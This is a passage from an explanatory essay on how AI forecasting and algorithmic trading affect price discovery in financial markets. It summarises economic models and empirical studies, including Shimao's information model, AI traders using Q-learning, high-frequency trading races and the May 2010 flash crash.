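Traders earn little from small corrections to a price. A trader who could correct a price from 60% to 65% would expect to make $5.29, less than the $8 that FutureSearch's system spent on one forecast. The sponsor would have to raise B to about $1,500, and risk losing about $1,050, to make that forecast worth buying. Research that requires visiting factories or interviewing suppliers would need a much larger subsidy.

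A company might pay this to learn whether its own product will be late. It is harder to find a sponsor for a question that matters a little to millions of people, because everyone can read the price without contributing. If Kadan and Manela's estimate is right, replacing the money that noise traders lose on American shares would have cost a sponsor about $21 billion in 2024.

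## Whether AI analysis displaces the search for new facts

Traders can profit from any forecast that is more accurate than the one implied by the price, even if it contains no new facts. Suppose one investor visits a company's supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong. Another uses AI to find a pattern in published reports that also points to strong sales. Both buy the shares and push up the price, but only the first has added information that wasn't already public. If investors stopped making such visits, a change that left no trace in public records wouldn't affect the price until the company reported it, however good their AI was.

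### Trading less on a private clue

Shimao uses these two investors to introduce a model of how AI changes what prices reveal. In the model, every investor can read the same public record of past prices, company payouts and economic indicators. Each also gets a free private clue, such as the supplier's news, which is right on average but contains some error. A better AI extracts more from the public record but doesn't improve the clue.

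When the clue becomes more favourable by one unit, and the price stays the same, the investor wants to hold

β / (γv)

more shares. Here β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast of the payoff, v is the variance that remains in that forecast, and γ is the investor's caution about risk. A better AI lowers β, because an investor who already expects strong sales learns less from the supplier. It also lowers v, which encourages larger positions.

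Shimao proves that, under certain conditions, the fall in β matters more than the fall in v. In one example, the investor's caution, the variance of the clue's error and the variance of the unpredictable part of the payoff are all 1. Given the public record and the price, whatever the clue is about has a variance of 1 at first, and a better AI cuts this to 1/4. β falls by 60%, from 1/2 to 1/5, but v falls by only 20%, from 1.5 to 1.2, because the AI can't reduce the unpredictable part. The response halves from 1/3 to 1/6, so an investor who would have bought 1,000 shares on the supplier's news buys 500.

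If every investor cut back like this while noise trading stayed the same, the clues would have half as much effect on total orders. This would double the typical error of anyone trying to infer the clues from the price.

The proof assumes that the AI gives the clue the same weight in all circumstances. Shimao constructs a counterexample in which a better AI distinguishes unusually large economic announcements from ordinary ones. Investors then trade less on their clues after ordinary announcements but more after unusual ones, and on average the price reveals more of what they privately know. Real AI systems can presumably make such distinctions too, so better software could reverse the tendency that the theorem describes.

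### What the price loses and gains

To see how large the effect might be, Shimao calculated what happens when 55% of investors upgrade from an algorithm that reads only the latest economic indicators to one that also reads the indicators, prices and payouts from three earlier periods. This upgrade is small compared with switching to a superhuman forecaster.

Shimao measures how clearly the price reveals private clues using precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Precision fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when investors first used the new algorithm, and to 2.07 after everyone had retrained on the new prices. The total fall of 16% means the typical error grew by about 9%.

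Investors who never upgraded caused most of the further loss from retraining. The price now contained some of the AI's analysis, so these investors could learn more from the price and gave less weight to their own clues. Precision fell to 1.99 when Shimao let only them retrain, but stayed at about 2.27 when only the upgraders retrained.

The same price became more useful to people with poor tools. Shimao compares a limited observer, who can analyse only the latest indicators, with an advanced observer, who can do everything the new algorithm does. The advanced observer learns only new facts from the price. The limited observer also picks up analysis that he or she could not have done:

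information for a limited observer = new facts + shared analysis

| Information in the price (nats) | Before the upgrade | After upgrade and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Shared analysis | 0.179 | 0.329 |
| Total for a limited observer | 0.357 | 0.484 |

The price therefore gave the advanced observer about 13% less information and the limited observer about 36% more. After seeing it, the advanced observer was left with 5% more uncertainty than before the upgrade, and the limited observer with 22% less.

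This gain depends on some people being unable to do the analysis themselves. If everyone could rent the better algorithm, nobody would need the shared analysis. The price would be useful only for its new facts, and it now contains fewer of them. People in this example would still know more overall, since an advanced observer is left with a variance of 0.128 after the upgrade, compared with 0.207 for a limited observer before it. But more of what they know would come from the public record and less from one another.

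Shimao tried 180 variations of the market, and the pattern held in all 147 that settled into a stable outcome. Simulated markets with trained neural networks gave similar but weaker results. As AI spread, seeing the price improved a limited observer's forecasts by 12.4% more than before and an advanced observer's by 6.8% less. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44% as others upgraded.

### When investors have to pay for their clues

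In Shimao's model, investors trade less on their clues as the AI improves, but they always have them. Real investors have to pay for a supplier visit and may stop if it no longer earns back its cost, as in the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Applying that model's formula for the value of a signal to Shimao's first example, the supplier's clue is worth 0.144 to an investor before the AI improves and 0.020 afterwards, a fall of 86%. If a visit costs 0.05, as research did in the earlier examples, it would be worthwhile before the improvement but not after.

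The incentive to look for facts therefore falls much more than the response to facts already found, which only halves. Some visits would probably continue, since each is worth more when fewer are made.

The result also depends on what the clue is about. Suppose the payoff has one part that AI can predict from public records and another that it can't, each with a variance of 1, and the supplier's clue is about the second part. Everything else is as before. If AI cuts the uncertainty about the predictable part to 1/4, the clue changes the forecast as much as before, but acting on it is less risky. The investor's response rises by 43% and the value of the clue by 38%, so better analysis makes supplier visits more attractive in this case.

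AI is thus most likely to displace research into facts it can infer some other way. For example, it can probably estimate a company's sales this quarter, because sales leave traces in many kinds of records, but it is less likely to infer a supplier's private decision to end a contract next year. As AI improves, it will probably be able to infer more facts, but the rest will become more valuable to anyone who can find them.

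### Tests outside the model

Shimao looked for related patterns in real company data, using two statistical models to predict how far a company's next reported earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. The data covered 58,807 combinations of company and quarter from 2018 to 2025. The simpler model used 14 pieces of older public information and the richer one used 54. Shimao then added the company's current share price, market value and past month's return to both models. This reduced the simpler model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

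As expected, the price was more useful to the forecaster that had done less analysis, though not very useful to either. However, the test can't show whether AI reduces the discovery of new facts, because it compares two forecasters reading the same prices rather than markets with more and less AI, and it contains no data on anyone's private clues.

Share prices also reacted less to earnings news that richer analysis could have predicted. Each unit of surprise that neither model predicted was associated with a two-day return of about 0.43%, compared with 0.12% for each unit that only the richer model predicted. Investors may already have traded on that analysis, but prices showed no detectable drift in the predicted direction in the weeks before the announcements. The predictable part may instead have mattered less to the companies' value.

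In another test, two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, received anonymised accounts for 50 company-quarters, along with a fictional research note predicting good or bad earnings. When the models also had the company's past share returns, changing the note by one unit moved GPT-5.2's forecast by 0.749 and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.707, about 6% less. Without the returns, the gap between the models was about half as large.

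Other results count against one possible explanation, that the newer model needed the note less because it learned more from the returns. Both models relied on the note more when they had the returns. In a trial with 20 other cases, most of the gap remained after Shimao secretly replaced the company's own returns with another company's. In a separate check, the returns didn't improve forecasts for the 50 cases.

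The models did behave as the theory predicts when the right answer was clear. In an exercise with invented data, the correct weight on the private note was 0.67 if the public record contained nothing useful and 0.24 if it contained twelve useful observations. Both models used almost exactly these weights. An AI adviser can therefore discount a private clue for good reasons, but the company data don't show that newer models are doing so.

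### AI traders that know only the price

Shimao's investors combine AI with their own clues, whereas *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) considers a market in which humans have all the private clues and AI traders have none. The AI traders use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, to learn how much to buy or sell at each price.

The AI traders start with different settings but, under certain conditions, all arrive at the same strategy, the best one available to a trader who sees only the price. Because they all try to buy at the same moments, they bid up the price, and each trader's profit approaches zero as their number grows.

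A fully strategic human, who infers as much as possible from the price and also has a private clue, always earns more than the AI. This almost follows from the assumptions, because such a person knows everything the AI knows plus the clue. Assuming that human traders are fully strategic is also generous, because people reason poorly about what others know.

The comparison with naive humans is more informative. They use their own clues sensibly but ignore what they could learn from the price, like the version of Ben who saw a price of 25p and did nothing. The AI earns more than they do when the price predicts the payoff better than their clues do.

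The AI's advantage is easiest to calculate if every human is naive. Suppose humans are 60% of the traders, the payoff has a standard deviation of 1, the model's trading cost is 1, and noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares the typical error in a human's clue with the typical error in what the AI can infer from the price.

| Error in the human's clue | Error in the AI's reading of the price | Who earns more |
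|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | Human |
| 1 | 0.33 | AI |
| 6 | 6.2 | Human |

The AI does better than a human when clues are of middling quality, because each person knows a little and the price combines what they know. When clues are excellent, a human does better by using one directly than the AI does by reading a noisy average of them all from the price. When clues are very poor, people hardly trade on them, so the AI can learn little from the price. If noise trading is above 0.3 in this example, the price is too noisy for the AI to do better than a human, whatever the quality of the clues.

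Dou and colleagues also allow some humans to be fully strategic. If half the humans are strategic, naive humans still always win when noise is above 0.3, and the AI is certain to win at some intermediate clue quality when noise is below 0.15. The AI does better after training in a market with more strategic humans. An AI can therefore be very good at learning from prices and still depend on the people whose trades it learns from.

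These AI traders can't replace human research because they add no facts to the price. Each AI's order depends only on the price, so anyone who knew its strategy could predict the order from the price and would learn nothing from it.

### If AI gathers the facts itself

The result depends on the assumption that AI traders have no private signals. Goldstein told a European Central Bank conference that humans would stay in the market because they may have sources that algorithms lack. The research assumes this human advantage but has not established it.

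Machines already collect some of these facts. In a working paper, Dugast and Foucault (2021) cite an estimate that asset managers spent more than $4 billion in 2017 on alternative data, such as web traffic and social media posts. They also cite a study in which combined satellite images from two providers, showing American retailers' car parks, improved forecasts of the retailers' quarterly earnings. Car counts that few people have are private information, like the supplier's news.

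The human–AI contest would turn out differently if the AI had its own clues. With a clue as good as a person's, the AI would be in the position of the fully strategic trader and would always earn more than a naive human. People would keep an advantage only where they could get better clues than the AI.

It would also weaken Shimao's result. In the example where investors halved their response to the supplier's news, AI improved only the analysis of public records. If AI also improved the clues, cutting their error variance from 1 to 0.4, investors would trade on them as strongly as they did at the start. Any larger improvement would make the price reveal more private information than it did at the start.

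This calculation assumes that investors' errors are unrelated and cancel out in the price. If investors all buy the same satellite images of a shop's car park, they will share the same mistakes, such as counting commuters' cars as customers'.

Interviews may be harder to automate than car counts. An AI could phone hundreds of suppliers in the time an analyst takes to visit one, but a supplier may say more to an analyst they have known for ten years than to an automated caller. If suppliers learned that a caller traded on their answers within seconds, they might refuse to talk or ask for payment. Some of what an analyst notices on a visit, such as a manager's unease, may also be the kind of tacit knowledge that Hayek's defenders have in mind.

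### Studying traders instead of companies

Better data processing can also shift investors' effort from studying companies to studying other traders. In *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019) model investors who choose between fundamental data, which help predict a company's payouts, and demand data, which help identify trades unrelated to the company's value. Demand data might come from a broker's record of customer orders or from social media posts that reveal investors' mood. In the model, technology improves equally for both kinds of data.

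Demand data contain no information about the company, but they help investors infer what others know from its price. Suppose the price reflects the sum of news about the company and noise from unrelated orders, each with a variance of 1. An investor who sees only the price can explain half of the variation in the news. If demand data also let the investor predict half of the variation in the noise, that share rises to two thirds, without any study of the company.

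Farboodi and Veldkamp don't expect research on companies to disappear. In their model, while data-processing technology is poor, investors mostly study companies, because few trades contain information that others could extract. As the technology improves, data on other investors' demand become more valuable, because they help investors extract information from prices. Investors trade on what they extract, which makes prices more informative and further extraction more profitable. Once information is plentiful, investors with similar knowledge compete away one another's profits, and company research and demand analysis grow in proportion to each other.

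In the model fitted to financial data, price informativeness kept rising even while investors gathered less fundamental data. The average trader knew more about companies because of information extracted from prices. Regulators commonly measure informativeness by how well prices predict company earnings. If that measure rises, they can conclude that traders know more in total, but not that anyone is discovering more.

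It also seems optimistic about facts that only a few people can discover. Removing the noise from a price reveals only what other traders have found out. If the only analyst who visited a supplier stops going, a perfect record of everybody's orders won't reveal what the supplier would have said.

Liquidity may not improve either, even though traders who use demand data readily buy from people who are selling for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. A share's value to its owner depends partly on its future price, which will react more to news if future traders are better informed. This makes the share riskier to hold now, so investors want a larger discount before they will buy a large block of shares.

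### Fast signals and slow research

Good research takes time, so traders with a quick, cheap forecast can take the profits before it is finished. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) shows that cheaper low-quality signals can reduce the demand for deeper analysis so much that prices end up less informative. The working version of the paper (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) describes two signals. The cheap one arrives first and either reveals the asset's value or is pure noise. The expensive one arrives later and shows whether the first was noise.

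Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £90 or £110 and trades at £100. A cheap signal that is genuine 80% of the time indicates that the share is worth £110, and people who trade on it push the price to £108. The deep analyst then finds out whether the signal was genuine. If it was, the analyst buys and makes £2, and if it was noise, the analyst sells and makes £8 on average. The average profit across both cases is £3.20 per share. If nobody had traded on the cheap signal, the analyst could have bought at £100 whenever it was genuine, for an average profit of £8.

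A very unreliable signal has the opposite effect. If it is genuine only 30% of the time, the analyst's average profit rises from £3 to £4.20 when others trade on it, because there are more mistakes to correct. In this simple version, cheap signals reduce the profit from deep research once they are genuine more than half the time. The threshold is somewhat lower in Dugast and Foucault's full model.

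A superhuman forecaster that read every report within seconds would provide a cheap and very reliable signal. If the signal were 95% reliable, it would cut the deep analyst's profit by nine tenths. The market would lose less from each analyst who left, since there would be fewer errors to find. But deep analysis in this model only checks the cheap signal. If the analyst also visited suppliers, the market would lose the facts from those visits too when the analyst left. Dugast and Foucault suggest that this mechanism might explain one study's finding that prices contained less information about future earnings where trading algorithms were more active.

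Dugast and Foucault's later paper, *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2025), is more encouraging. It models fund managers who search data for predictors of an asset's payoff and stop when they find one that is good enough. More data improve the best predictors but can lead managers to search less. In the model, prices still always become more informative, which can reduce the managers' average performance. In the working version, everyone trades at the same time, so a less accurate signal can't reach the market before a better one. Which of the two models better fits an AI forecaster therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster delivers the same research sooner or finds things that slower research would have missed.

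Speed also affects how far ahead people look. According to *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, when information about near-term earnings becomes easier to get, analysts may make better short-term forecasts but worse long-term ones. If AI has the same effect, a share price could become a better guide to next quarter's profit but a worse guide to whether to build a factory that takes ten years to pay for itself.

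## What algorithmic trading has done to price discovery

Some trading firms have already had a large technological advantage over everyone else. As recently as the 1990s, people handled most trades. Computers then took over, and the firms with the fastest ones could act on news before a person could finish reading the headline. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when and how to place orders. High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading in which firms compete on reaction times of thousandths or millionths of a second.

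### Cheaper trading and faster adjustment

If algorithms are most active in stocks that are cheap to trade, they may have lowered the trading costs or chosen stocks where costs were already low. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, separated these explanations by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, a specialist published the best buying and selling prices for each stock by hand. The exchange then began to publish them automatically, one group of stocks at a time, which gave trading programs quicker feedback. In large companies' shares, spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell.

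According to the published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), trades also contributed less to price discovery while quotes became more informative. For example, if the oil price falls, a market maker's program can lower its quote for an oil company's shares before anyone sells to it at the old price. The share price then reflects the news without the market maker first losing money on a trade.

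Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, looked at what the fast firms themselves bought and sold. The exchange NASDAQ gave them records of trades in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, with the trades of 26 high-frequency firms marked. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading in the largest stocks and 18% in the smallest. Brogaard and colleagues treated each second's price as the sum of two parts:

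price = lasting value + temporary error

A share price can be split into a lasting value and a temporary error. News about a company changes the lasting value. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares may change only the temporary error, by pushing the price down for a few seconds. On average, high-frequency firms bought when the lasting value was about to rise and when the temporary error had made the price too low. They did so on the most volatile days as well.

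These improvements were small. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by the fast firms was associated with a rise of 0.0021 percent in lasting value, or about a tenth of a cent on a $50 share. Their trades predicted prices at most three or four seconds ahead. Part of the information they traded on was public, such as economic announcements and the balance of buy and sell orders waiting on the exchange. Brogaard and colleagues also found that the firms imposed adverse selection on slower traders. The researchers could not observe how quickly prices would have adjusted without the fast firms.

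### What prices anticipate

Prices can react to an announcement within a second and still have contained little of the news the day before. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of a company's earnings news reached its share price early. He compared the price change around the announcement with the change over the whole month leading up to and including it:

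share of the news that came late = change around the announcement / change over the month

If a share rises by £10 over the month and £5 of that comes with the announcement, investors had worked out half the news beforehand. The more they find out in advance, the smaller the jump on the day.

Across 54,879 combinations of company and quarter, prices before announcements contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation of additional algorithmic trading. In the example, a 10% fall would mean the share rose by £4.50 before the announcement and £5.50 on the day.

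Algorithms could cause this by making research less profitable. An investor who wants to buy 100,000 shares after weeks of studying a company will usually split the order into small pieces to avoid moving the price. If a program recognises the pattern and buys before the investor has finished, the remaining pieces cost more. Paying an average of 10p more per share would cost the investor £10,000, which could make the research unprofitable. A study by Hirschey, cited by Brogaard and colleagues, found that high-frequency firms' buying in one second predicted other traders' buying in the seconds that followed.

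A randomised experiment supports Weller's result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission raised the tick size for randomly chosen smaller companies from one cent to five, so a trader had to outbid a waiting order by at least five cents to get ahead of it. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) found that algorithmic trading fell on all four of its measures, while investors did more research before earnings announcements. A later version reports that prices before announcements reflected the coming earnings better and that more people visited the commission's online archive of company filings. Prices and trading volume also reacted less on the day of the announcement.

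The experiment can't show whether investors did more research because there were fewer algorithms or because the larger tick protected their orders in some other way. But the regulator chose the companies at random, so it's hard to attribute the result to algorithms preferring companies nobody studies.

These findings and the favourable ones are compatible because they cover different stretches of time. Suppose analysts find half of a quarter's news ten trading days before the announcement, and the price takes ten minutes to absorb the other half once it is public. More algorithms cut those ten minutes to almost nothing, but analysts find 10% less of the news than before, so only 45% of it reaches the price early. Half of the news now arrives ten minutes sooner, while 5% arrives ten trading days later, which is 3,900 minutes of trading. If we weight each part of the news by the length of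 its delay, the loss is 39 times the gain, but a study of only the minutes after the announcement would detect just the gain.

Neither change matters much to a manager deciding whether to build a factory, because the manager can wait two weeks for the quarter's results. The loss would be more serious if investors also stopped researching what a company will earn several years ahead.

### The race to be first

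Fast firms can also profit from information they all receive at the same moment. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute this to exchanges accepting orders at any instant and processing them one at a time. Even when ten firms react to the same news with identical equipment, one comes first and takes the profit.

Suppose a market maker offers shares at £100.01, and a jump in share-index futures in Chicago implies the shares are now worth £100.05. Nine fast firms try to buy at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. If all ten are equally quick, the market maker loses 4p per share nine times out of ten. It has to charge everyone a wider spread to cover these losses, even though nobody had private information.

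Budish and colleagues estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year. Firms competed for this money by building faster links. Microwave transmission cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. Each faster link gave its owner an advantage until rivals caught up, but investors gained almost nothing from learning the futures price half a millisecond sooner.

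They propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them at one price. The nine firms would have to outbid one another for the shares, which would push the price up to £100.05. The market maker would also usually have time to cancel its offer.

Ordinary market data don't show how common these races are, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message, including the failed ones, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. A typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five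 to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these shares. The three most successful firms won 55% of the races, and the top six won 82%. The top six took about 80% of the shares on offer in races but supplied only 42%, which means much of their profit came from slower traders.

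An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues calculated that races added a cost equal to 0.0053% of the value of all other trading. The average trade cost just over 0.03% of its value, so ending the races would have made trading about 17% cheaper, saving about 50p on a £10,000 purchase. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake across the world's stock markets, roughly a quarter of what Kadan and Manela estimate all informed traders earned on American shares in 2024.

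Trading was still much cheaper than it had been on the trading floor. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come in the 1990s and early to mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second. The benefits therefore came mainly from automation, and the later race for speed added expense but little benefit.

### Speed and foresight

The race also rewards a few firms far more than the rest. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The median firm took in 6,990 kronor a day (about $900), while a firm at the 90th percentile took in 61,354 kronor (about $7,900). A firm's speed rank explained its revenue better than its absolute speed did. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that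 moved up in speed rank earned more.

The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second to 10 over the five years, and the next few firms nearly caught up. The leaders' share of the revenue didn't fall, although this kind of competition would reduce it in an ordinary industry. New firms also entered, but they were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

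The Swedish market kept working even though a few traders regularly beat everyone else, and an AI firm might hold a similarly lasting lead. However, the comparison with forecasting fails in several ways.

Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms made no more per krona traded than the others. They reached more opportunities but were no better at judging them. A firm with a better forecast would make more on each trade and wouldn't need to trade first. If it knew that a company's profits would double next year, it could still profit by buying an hour after its rivals had finished trading on today's news.

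Second place is also worth more in forecasting than in high-speed trading. A firm that reacts to the futures price a millionth of a second late gets nothing, but the second-best forecaster may know something the best one has missed. The contest becomes a race only when two firms have the same forecast, as in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model.

Foresight has larger benefits and costs than speed. If the fastest firm in London had closed, its rivals would have put the same information into the price almost immediately, whereas if the only firm able to foresee a company's decline closed, the price might stay wrong for a year. But a market maker who loses half a tick to a fast firm might lose several percent of a share's price to a much better forecaster. The 17% saving is therefore a poor guide to how far AI forecasters would widen spreads.

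### Whether prices predict earnings better than before

If trading technology had seriously damaged price discovery, share prices should have become worse at predicting companies' later earnings. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* (Hombert, 2021) describes how Bai, Philippon and Savov tested this in 2016. They first predicted companies' future earnings from current accounts alone, then added the share price and measured how much the prediction improved. For example, if accounts explained 40% of the differences in later earnings and adding the price raised this to 46%, the price would have contributed six percentage points.

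Over about 50 years, American share prices came to contribute more to predicting earnings both one and five years ahead. But Hombert points out that this rise began long before algorithms became common in the early 2000s, and he attributes it to computers steadily making information easier to process. The rise is evidence against a collapse in price discovery, but it doesn't show that algorithms helped.

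The average also hides opposite trends. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2022) found that prices had become more informative for large companies but less informative for those outside the S&P 500. According to *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026), the same study found that investors had greatly increased their data processing only for large, fast-growing companies, because data about these companies were worth the most.

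This fits the way algorithms learn, since a large company produces more data and has a longer history of accounts, while a young one may have only a few years of either. Better tools have so far improved prices least for the companies that were hardest to price. Hombert notes that better prices for large companies are valuable because those companies make up much of the economy, but that a great deal of innovation happens in new firms.

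The rising average is also consistent with Weller's finding. He compared stocks with more and less algorithmic trading, so prices could have improved over the decades, but by less than they would have without algorithmic trading. Prices can also become better at predicting earnings without anyone discovering more facts about companies, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model.

### Funds that adopt AI

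Huang and You looked for the effects of AI itself, using 3,642 American mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. They counted a fund as an AI fund from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise. To identify that expertise, they had a language model read managers' biographies. By 2023 there were 172 such funds, about 8% of the total. They paired each with a fund that had not adopted AI but had been similar in size, age, number of stocks and trading activity.

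The AI funds began to trade more often, raising their quarterly turnover from about 60% of the portfolio to 81%, while turnover at the matched funds stayed near 60%. Huang and You also checked whether the companies each fund bought later earned more. After a fund adopted AI, a purchase worth 1% of its portfolio predicted extra earnings growth of about 0.5% of the company's assets over the next year, compared with the matched fund. In the third year, growth was lower by about the same amount. Most purchases were much smaller than 1% of the portfolio, so the typical effect was also much smaller.

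The results were similar when Huang and You included only stocks that a fund had held both before and after adopting AI, so the funds had not simply moved into companies with more predictable short-term earnings. The gap also widened after Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and when satellite images of a company's sites became available.

When an existing shareholder adopted AI, a company's share price also became a better guide to earnings over the next year and a worse guide to earnings in the third year. The company's investment responded less to its share price. Huang and You say that this needn't make investment worse, because managers may have noticed the change in prices and turned to better sources of information.

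The evidence about the funds is stronger than the evidence about prices. AI funds owned only 3.3% of the average company, and the comparison included companies in which the adopting fund held as little as 1%. One such shareholder seems unlikely to noticeably change how well the price reflected earnings three years away. When Huang and You used a second measure of price informativeness and measured AI ownership by the share of the company held, the long-term decline was not statistically significant. A fund that hired an AI specialist may also have decided to trade on shorter horizons anyway, although matching and the other checks make this less likely.

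Two features of long-term forecasting could explain the shift. First, there are few examples to learn from. Ten years of quarterly accounts cover 40 quarters but allow only 28 forecasts of earnings three years later, and most of those overlap. Second, a correct long-term forecast takes longer to pay off. A fund that is right about next quarter can take its profit within weeks, while one that is right about 2029 has to hold the shares through any surprises before then.

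The first problem may be less serious for newer AI. Most of the data come from before ChatGPT, when funds mainly used programs that learned statistical patterns from past numbers. A language model can read about a company's managers, rivals and technology, and reason from what happened to thousands of other firms, so it isn't limited to 28 examples. But better forecasting doesn't solve the second problem. Even if AI improved forecasts equally at every horizon, funds would still have a reason to use it first on the trades that make money soonest.

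AI traders can also disrupt one another's learning. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated trading programs that used neural networks to learn by trial and error in markets modelled on ten American stocks. The programs, which saw only public information, made returns harder to predict from public signals and reduced the effect of temporary changes in supply on prices, both signs of a better market. But the random orders each program placed while experimenting made prices harder for the others to learn from. As the number of programs grew, the market fell further short of what traders who already understood it would have achieved. A firm that tests its program on old prices won't see this problem, because old prices don't react to its rivals' experiments.

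The effect of ChatGPT is harder to measure because most investors could start using it on the same day. LeCompte's *AIs Changing Markets?* describes a study by Stanco and Chung that compares American stocks in the year before its launch in November 2022 with the year after. They separate large, old companies, which a chatbot has plenty of information about, from small, young ones. Comparing the two groups removes anything that affected both equally, but the launch also made investors more enthusiastic about large technology companies. Trading in those companies' shares could have changed even if nobody had asked a chatbot about them. The second year also ended in November 2023, far too early to test long-term forecasts. Earnings for the third year after the launch were reported only in late 2025 and early 2026.

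## Flash crashes

The studies of algorithmic trading described so far average over months or years, so a few terrible minutes hardly affect their results. A flash crash is a large price move, usually a fall, that reverses within minutes and that no genuine news explains. While it lasts, the price is a very poor guide to what an asset is worth, and anyone who has to sell can lose a lot of money.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

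The best-known flash crash hit American shares on 6 May 2010. Prices had already fallen about 4% that day when they dropped another 5–6% in under five minutes. They recovered most of that second drop by three o'clock.

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund company Waddell & Reed started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

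The company used a program that was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy trading doesn't always mean there are plenty of buyers, because fast traders may be passing the same contracts back and forth. If this raised trading from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would double its own sales from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute, although nobody new wanted to hold any.

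The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders bought some of them at first, then sold about 2,000 as the price fell. In the last 14 seconds of the fall, according to the regulators' staff, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

Buy orders were disappearing at the same time. An exchange lists waiting orders in an order book. If buyers are waiting for 1,000 shares at every penny below the current price, a sale of 5,000 shares lowers the price by 5p. If buyers cancel nine tenths of those orders, the same sale lowers it by 50p. By 2:45:28, the E-mini's order book had buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. A sale of about $57 million would have used up all of them.

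At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its system does this when stop orders, which sell once the price falls to a chosen level, could trigger one another and move the price by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, buying orders began to return in those five seconds. The price stopped falling when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it had almost recovered.

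Many individual shares did worst after the pause. Traders who had bought cheap E-minis were selling shares against them, and many market makers' programs had shut themselves off while people checked whether the prices were real. Investors' stop orders then arrived in markets with almost no buyers. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's shares briefly traded for almost $100,000 each. Such prices came from stub quotes, which market makers post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote, never expecting anyone to accept them.

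More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but not those of someone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price. Cancelling trades also gives people a reason not to buy in a crash. A trader might buy a $40 share for $10 and sell it for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader owes a share and has to buy one for $40.

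### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues (including Albert Kyle, whose model of informed trading appeared earlier) had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000, and those 16 normally accounted for about a third of trading volume.

The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, on the day of the crash or before it. A group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000. At its average pace, it would have filled the capacity of both groups in a little over two minutes, and other buyers would have had to take the rest.

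During the fall, the fast traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous days, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. The findings of Kirilenko and colleagues therefore give little support to the idea that high-frequency traders suddenly began trading differently. But the fast traders' usual trading may have been harmful enough. They made 55% of the sales that used up the last 100 contracts of buying orders before the best available price dropped, compared with 34% of all sales that filled standing buying orders. This does little harm when other buyers are waiting at slightly lower prices, but more when the order book is nearly empty.

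The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show whether the fast firms cancelled their buy orders just before the price collapsed.

### Rival explanations

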